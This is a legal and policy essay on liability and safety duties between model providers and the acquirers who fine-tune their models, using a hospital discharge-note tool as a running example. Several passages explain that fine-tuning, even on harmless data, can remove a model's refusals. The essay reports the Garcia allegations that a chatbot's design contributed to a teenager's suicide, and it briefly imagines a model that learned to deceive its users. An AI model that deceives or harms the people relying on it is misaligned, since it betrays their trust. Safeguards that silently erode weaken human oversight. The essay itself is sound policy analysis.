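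To prove defective design under the Restatement, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Such a design is easier to identify for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider could test finished models or add safety examples. It is harder to identify for open weights, because no known method keeps safeguards in place against a determined attacker. A claimant could argue that the provider should have kept the model on its own servers, but the provider would answer that a hosted model is a different product, not a safer design of the same one.

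A claim based on inadequate warnings may be simpler, because a provider can easily state in the model card that harmless training data may weaken refusals and that acquirers should test again. The claimant would still have to show that the warning would have made a difference. It would have made little difference to a hospital that had already read the research.

### Component suppliers and later changes

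American courts often protect companies that supply a sound, general-purpose component. A steelmaker, for example, isn't usually responsible for a badly designed ladder made from its steel. Under the Restatement, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

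A provider that only publishes weights resembles a steelmaker supplying a manufacturer, provided the weights themselves aren't defective. A provider whose engineers choose data and settings with the customer is much closer to a joint designer. Self-service fine-tuning falls in between, because the provider runs the training but may know little about the product that will use the model.

Manufacturers can also defend themselves by blaming changes that somebody made after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court rejected the design claim against the manufacturer, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew about the alteration. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a teenager lost his hand in a meat grinder after somebody had removed its guard, the same court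 held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the dangers of foreseeable alterations, even if the original design was safe.

A model's refusals are a little like the guard on the grinder. Under the New York approach, if an acquirer removed them, the provider might defeat a design claim but still face a claim that it gave no warning. Courts in many other states also allow design claims if the modification was foreseeable. A provider that offers fine-tuning would struggle to argue that fine-tuning was unforeseeable, though it might argue that a particular use or dataset was. The comparison is imperfect because an acquirer can weaken a model's refusals without noticing, whereas people usually know when they have removed a metal guard.

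### The claim against Google in Garcia

A Florida case tested how the component rule might apply to AI. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used its app, Character.AI. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on the underlying technology. In May 2025 the federal trial court refused to dismiss most of the claims. It was willing to treat the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

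Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app or shown that Google was substantially involved in integrating one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. The court disagreed. Garcia had alleged that Google invented and first built the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, helped integrate its models and gave Character AI access to its cloud infrastructure. She also alleged that integrating the model made the app defective and caused Setzer's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes these allegations.

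Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge referred to Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement". Only a claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress failed. Google told ABC7 News that it strongly disagreed and had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

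The ruling didn't establish that Google was liable, because at that stage a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement also covered Character.AI's founders and that the defendants settled four other cases.

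So no jury decided whether Google had supplied a defective component, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. It still helps people suing a model's provider by showing that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it. But the alleged relationship was unusually close, so a provider whose only contact with an acquirer is a free download could easily argue that its case is different.

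Congress could replace some of this uncertainty with a national rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that deployed someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Courts would have to decide when fine-tuning is a substantial modification, particularly if the developer sells fine-tuning as a feature. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

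### How contracts move the cost

Providers use contracts to pass the cost of claims to acquirers, most simply through a disclaimer. Mixtral 8×7B and gpt-oss, for example, are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides them "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND". A hospital that downloaded either model would find it hard to sue the provider for breach of contract if the model performed badly.

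Other licences also require the acquirer to pay for claims against the provider. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to indemnify the company against "any claim by any third party" related to their use or distribution of the model. If a patient sued Meta over a Llama model that a hospital had fine-tuned, Meta could ask the hospital to cover the cost.

Indemnities can also protect customers, but often not when they have changed the model. In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI promised to defend customers against some intellectual property claims, but excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by anyone other than OpenAI. With hosted fine-tuning, the parties could disagree about who modified the model, since the customer supplies the data and OpenAI runs the training. The promise covered only intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't have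 applied to a patient's injury.

Acceptable use policies work less directly, by forbidding certain uses and letting the provider cut off customers who break the rules. A ban on medical use may help a provider argue that it never consented to a hospital's modification. However, forbidding a common use doesn't make it unforeseeable. If the provider knew that hundreds of clinics were ignoring the ban, a court might give the policy little weight.

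These terms divide the cost between a provider and a hospital, but they can't take away the right to sue from a patient who never agreed to them. Under Article 15 of the European Union directive, a company can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, even if that person signed it. Under the American Restatement, sellers of new products likewise can't use disclaimers to defeat personal injury claims.

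An indemnity also protects a company only up to the amount the other party can pay. Suppose a provider pays a patient €400,000 and has a full indemnity from the start-up that fine-tuned the model. If the start-up has €50,000 left and no insurance, the provider bears the other €350,000. Reed Smith therefore advises companies to check their insurance as well as their supply contracts. For a small acquirer, giving an unlimited indemnity could be the largest cost of using a free model.

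### One hospital, three causes

Suppose an EU hospital builds a tool like Aarau's in 2027, using weights that a company released commercially that year. The tool drafts a discharge note with ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. A physician overlooks the error, and the patient suffers a serious bleed that costs her €400,000. She may have a separate malpractice claim, but the physician's mistake doesn't reduce what a liable manufacturer owes her under the directive.

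The fault may have been in the model at delivery. Suppose the model sometimes drops a decimal point, turning 0.5 into 5, and the hospital's tests find the same error rate before and after fine-tuning. The patient can recover the full amount from either the hospital, as manufacturer of the tool, or the provider, as manufacturer of a defective component. The hospital can't use the defence for parts that a modification didn't affect, because it built the tool rather than modifying someone else's. It could try to recover the money from the provider, which might answer that it never offered its general model for writing prescriptions and that the tool's design was at fault because it lacked an automatic dose check.

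In an American court, the patient could argue that the component itself was defective. The hospital's own tests would support her case against the provider, but they would also make the hospital look negligent if it knew about the missing decimal points and used the model anyway.

Now suppose the original model copied doses correctly and the hospital's data caused the error. The software that removed patients' details from old notes mistook some doses for parts of dates and altered them, so the model learned to write wrong numbers. The hospital is liable. The provider can show that the weights it released did not have the defect, and under American law it would count as the supplier of a sound component.

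The result could change if the provider had run the training on its own service. The modification would then probably be within the provider's control, so it could not avoid liability by proving that the defect arose later. The patient could recover full damages from the provider, which would have to seek the money from the hospital. The provider might invoke the defence for component makers by arguing that the hospital's data amounted to instructions from the manufacturer of the finished product. No court has considered whether training data can count as such instructions.

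The hardest case arises when neither side's contribution alone would have caused the injury. Suppose the original model fills in a typical dose when the record contains none, but adds a clear reminder that a physician must check it. The hospital's past notes contain no such reminders, because the physicians who wrote them knew the doses. Fine-tuning on those notes trains the model to omit the reminder, but it still fills in missing doses.

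The provider would argue that its model was safe at delivery because the reminder worked. The patient would reply that a safeguard is defective if ordinary training on discharge notes removes it, and that the provider should have expected hospitals to train the model this way. If the court accepts her argument, both companies are liable for the whole €400,000. The hospital's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the provider's liability to her.

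The companies would then divide the cost between themselves. If a national court assigned 70% to the hospital and the provider had already paid the patient, the provider could recover €280,000. With an enforceable indemnity like the one in Meta's licence, it might recover all €400,000. In the United States, a court would consider whether the provider should have warned hospitals that fine-tuning could remove the reminder. Many states have limited joint liability, so the patient might have to collect each company's share separately, and lose part of her compensation if one of them couldn't pay.

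## Should safety duties fall on the provider, the acquirer or both?

Both should have safety duties, but for different parts of the problem. The provider is usually better placed to deal with flaws in the original model and with the general effects of fine-tuning. The acquirer knows its own data and how people will use the fine-tuned model. Liability law can already make either pay after an injury, so the policy dispute is mainly about what each should have to do beforehand.

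Williams and colleagues describe three options, which governments could combine: regulate acquirers directly, require providers to limit the risks of later modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (the law on compensation for injuries). How well each works depends on who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it most cheaply, who has the information and who can pay.

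### Three options for governments

If acquirers have duties of their own, a regulator can act directly against a company whose fine-tuning made a model dangerous. An acquirer might have to register, test its modified model, restore any safeguards that fine-tuning removed, and report incidents. Qi and colleagues argue that a company that tunes a model for a school tutoring app should invest as much in safety as the original developer did.

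The main difficulty with placing safety duties on acquirers is their number. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023, though many of them probably never fine-tuned anything. Williams and colleagues expect compliance costs to fall hardest on small companies. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules if they thought nobody would check. Large fines might not stop them. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation LawAI, cites evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity.

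Rules for providers cover fewer companies than rules for acquirers, and most providers have money and experts. A provider might have to test how fine-tuning changes its model, vet customers, monitor their training, or leave a safety margin so that the model stays acceptable after likely modifications. But providers can't foresee every use, and most of these controls don't work on downloaded weights. Williams and colleagues warn that a provider might respond to such rules by banning fine-tuning, or by storing customers' conversations for long periods to check on them.

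Tort law can deal with harms that no legislator thought of, and it targets only harms that have happened. But courts adapt slowly, and injured people know much less about a model than its developers do. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern the most advanced developers, noting that society relies on those developers to discover the risks. Voluntary guidance is quicker to introduce and lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory, but companies can ignore it.

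| | Duties on acquirers | Duties on providers | Tort law and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can foresee the harm? | Acquirers know their field, but may not expect fine-tuning to weaken refusals | Providers can study the effects of fine-tuning, but can't predict every use | Lawmakers don't have to foresee it |
| Who can prevent it cheaply? | Acquirers, if the fault is in their data or product | Providers, if every copy has the fault | Each company decides for itself what to do |
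| Who has the information? | Acquirers depend partly on what providers tell them | Hosts can see the training data, but publishers of weights can't | The injured person has to get it from the companies |
| Who can pay? | Many acquirers are small | Large companies can, but volunteer projects can't | It depends on whom the injured person can find and sue |

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both providers and acquirers. They say governments that regulate providers should also require them to consider how acquirers might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments would impose direct duties on acquirers only if modified models continued to cause harm despite these measures.

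Even then, the duties would apply only if the model was already regulated and the acquirer either had knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards or had another reason to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. The acquirer would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

This plan keeps providers accountable and spares most acquirers. A cautious start also makes sense because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, verifiable cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce". But a hospital that accidentally weakened a model's refusals would usually fall outside the rules, since it wouldn't know what it had done. A warning from the provider that the hospital's kind of fine-tuning is risky could bring it within them. Providers would then have a reason to warn against almost everything, so a regulator would need to require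 specific warnings backed by tests.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A common principle in the economics of law is that responsibility should go to the *cheapest cost avoider*, whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Manta, in *Best Cost Avoider*, traces the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. The goal is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, so a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents isn't worth taking.

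Suppose 100 hospitals fine-tune the same model to draft discharge notes, and a flaw would cause an average of €20,000 of harm at each, or €2 million in total. The flaw could be in the original model, if it sometimes drops a decimal point from a dose, or in the hospitals' data, if the software that removes patients' details has altered some doses.

| Flaw | Cost if the provider prevents it | Cost if the hospitals prevent it |
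|---|---|---|
| The original model drops decimal points | €300,000 for one repair | €10,000 each for an automatic dose check, €1 million in total |
| The hospitals' notes contain altered doses | €15,000 to inspect each hospital's notes, €1.5 million in total | €5,000 each to compare a sample with the original records, €500,000 in total |

The provider should deal with the decimal points and the hospitals with the altered notes. The first answer depends on how many hospitals use the model. One repair costing *F* is cheaper than *n* separate precautions costing *a* each when

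*F* < *na*.

With these figures, it costs less for the provider to act once more than 30 hospitals use the model. If only ten did, it would be cheaper for each hospital to install a dose check.

People who disagree about AI liability often have different harms in mind. An article for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm with its own compliance team is much better placed than a model's developer to prevent breaches of securities law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research suggesting that developers tend to be the ones who can prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially when models act more independently or operators know much less than developers. Both positions can be right, since a broker knows the rules on financial advice but would struggle to discover that a model had learned to deceive its users.

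Even for a single kind of harm, it can be unclear who should be responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* counts the legal scholars Price and Cohen among those who favour placing responsibility on developers. But *Mapping AI Policy* quotes them as writing that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position" to avoid harm from medical AI at the lowest cost.

Both the provider and the acquirer can help keep safeguards from weakening during fine-tuning. The provider can work out once which settings do the least damage and publish them, and the acquirer can test the finished model, but neither step is enough alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to argue that, when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in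 preventing it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends joint liability for developers and deployers when a system keeps changing in response to user data. A fine-tuned model doesn't keep changing by itself, but the best remedy may still require both companies to cooperate.

The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost may be unable to pay for it when it occurs. For physical injuries, Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with the cost of cover included in the product's price. This would help a patient injured by a hospital's AI tool if the start-up that sold the tool had since failed. Legislators would still have to decide whether the start-up or the provider of its model should fund the cover.

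### How a duty on one company can make another relax

A safety rule for one company can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general AI model and an acquirer that adapts it, with the two sharing the revenue. The paper found that a weak safety standard for the acquirer alone can make the final product less safe than no standard.

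A simple version of their model shows how. Let *b*₀ be the safety that the provider builds in and *b*₁ the safety of the finished product. Each company earns 2 for every unit of final safety, because customers pay more for safer products, and its cost is the square of the safety it adds:

provider's profit = 2*b*₁ − *b*₀²

acquirer's profit = 2*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Without rules, each company adds one unit, because any more would cost it more than it earned.

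| Rule | Provider adds | Acquirer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Acquirer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The acquirer must bring the product to at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| The provider must add at least 1.5, and the acquirer must bring the product to at least 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Under the weak rule, the provider can stop investing in safety because the acquirer has to make up the difference. The acquirer accepts this because a small profit is better than none. With suitable duties on both, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without rules, since each benefits from the safety the other has to add. A strict standard of 3 for the acquirer alone would make the product equally safe but leave the acquirer with almost no profit.

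An article in Fast Company Middle East makes the same point about food. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and large suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

These results are theoretical, and they depend on providers having a commercial reason to invest in safety. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, the provider may already be investing so little that a rule for acquirers can't reduce that investment further. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), another theoretical study, assumes that providers can charge more for access to safer models. That incentive is weaker for a company that gives its weights away. The study also finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety but may slow adoption, while subsidies avoid slowing adoption but require public money.

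The EU AI Act somewhat resembles the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about. It requires safety checks from companies that build high-risk systems, but mainly documentation from providers of ordinary general-purpose models. Requiring those providers to test the effects of common kinds of fine-tuning would reduce the imbalance.

### Could duties on providers end open release?

A provider that publishes a model's weights can't supervise how people use them, so holding it responsible for every later use could make open release unaffordable. Suppose 400,000 people download a model, and each download has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to €10 million of harm. The expected cost is €4 million. A company that gave the model away would have no sales revenue to cover this cost and could do almost nothing to reduce it after release.

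Closing the model would also end work that the provider had little reason to do itself, such as adapting it to minority languages. Independent researchers could no longer change its weights to study how it fails. *Mapping AI Policy* cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that "AI safety is not a model property" because whether an output is harmful depends on its context. If they are right, whoever decides how the model is used should bear most of the safety duties.

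Defenders of open models also argue that regulators should look at *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with what is already available.

Following a 2024 paper by Kapoor and others, Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if a model only provides what people can already get cheaply and easily. They would match precautions to the model's abilities. A model about as good as the best closed ones would need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, while one well below that level would need only simplified tests and industry self-regulation.

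This is a good argument against strict duties for weak models, but regulators need to choose the baseline carefully, because every release raises it. If ten successive models each added 5% to the existing risk, the total would rise by 63%. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that risk can accumulate this way and that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

Marginal risk also matters little for accidents. A wrong dose harms a patient just as much if other free models make the same mistake. A provider can cite marginal risk to help justify releasing its weights, but an acquirer is still responsible for testing its own product.

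### When many people change the same model

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, raise a problem with leaving safety to acquirers. People can now share the work of fine-tuning by training one model across many computers or combining models they tuned separately. For example, one person can adapt a model to a language and another can adapt it to a task, and the combined model can then do the task in that language. Testing such models for dangerous abilities takes time and expert help, and a regulator would struggle to make scattered and possibly anonymous contributors do it.

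In the paper's workshop abstract, the researchers describe this as "diffusing responsibility for harms". The full paper leaves liability to future research, so it shows that oversight becomes harder but not that nobody is responsible.

Shared responsibility can still lead to neglect. Suppose a €15,000 test would prevent €50,000 of harm. A single owner who had to pay for the harm would buy the test. If ten contributors each expected to pay a tenth of the damages, the test would save each of them only €5,000, so none would buy it alone. They could split the bill, but strangers who combine each other's adapters online are unlikely to organise that.

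One remedy is to make the organisation that puts the finished model into use responsible for testing it, however many people contributed. A clinic or a company like Airbnb is easy to find, and it can refuse a model that comes without adequate records. This won't help with anonymous users who want to cause harm, for whom the provider's decision before release and controls at the sites that distribute models matter more. Those controls are still weak. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the original developer's restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

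### Positions taken in 2026

Recent proposals mostly divide the duties among several parties, but they don't resolve the hardest cases. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues call for safety processes at providers, acquirers, hosting services and companies that deploy models. They say it is "not yet settled" who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Zhipu, which helped write the framework, would benefit if that responsibility fell on others, but the description of the law is fair.

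According to Tse and colleagues, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify which uses are forbidden. Thinking Machines also leaves part of the safety work to acquirers by advising them to test Inkling before deployment.

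CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends that responsibility follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published Schnurr's papers on the Act, suggests that the AI Office support Schnurr's contract-based approach with voluntary template contract terms. These templates would help little where acquirers simply download the weights.

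Henderson and colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers should concentrate on overseeing use, sharing information and reducing risks, not on whether a model is open or closed. This makes sense for acquirers, since a hospital should test its tool either way, but it works less well for providers, whose control depends on whether they host the model.

### What other industries do

Aviation places the duty on whoever makes the change. Williams and colleagues explain that a company in the United States or the EU that wants to modify a certified aircraft, such as by fitting fuel-saving wing tips, needs a supplemental type certificate. The company must show that the whole aircraft remains safe, not just that the new part works. Minor changes face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign may require an entirely new certificate.

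Testing the whole product makes sense for fine-tuning too, because training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others. But aviation regulators start with an aircraft they have already certified, and most AI models have no equivalent approval. It is also harder to tell in advance which changes to a model are minor, because the amount of training is a poor predictor of its effect. Lighter treatment of minor changes to AI models would therefore have to depend on test results.

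Drug regulation offers two other possible approaches. In the EU and Britain, a company can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs permission before making changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. Manufacturers of generic drugs must show that their product is equivalent to the original drug. Williams and colleagues suggest that an acquirer could similarly have to show that its modified model meets the original model's safety standards.

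Requiring acquirers to show that a fine-tuned model is as safe as the original would be a useful minimum, and a hospital could meet it by running the same tests on both versions. The comparison with generic drugs fails because a generic drug should do the same job as the original, whereas acquirers often fine-tune a model for a new one. A model that was safe enough for writing emails could remain just as safe by the original tests and still be unsuitable for drafting prescriptions, so the acquirer would also need to test it for the new purpose.

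Other industries put more of the burden on the supplier. Under EU law, companies selling certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. A company that hosts a model could check its fine-tuning customers in much the same way. But if the weights are downloadable, a single approved buyer could make unlimited copies, which isn't possible with chemicals.

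American manufacturers of food additives must give their customers adequate directions for safe use. A provider could similarly publish the fine-tuning settings it has tested. But an additive can have a known safe limit, and nobody has found a safe limit for fine-tuning that holds across models and datasets.

Food traceability may be the easiest idea to adopt. Under EU law, each food business must be able to identify who supplied a product and which business received it, so that authorities can trace contamination in both directions. A provider of free model weights can't list everyone who downloads them, but a rule could at least require each acquirer to name the parent model when it passes on its own version.
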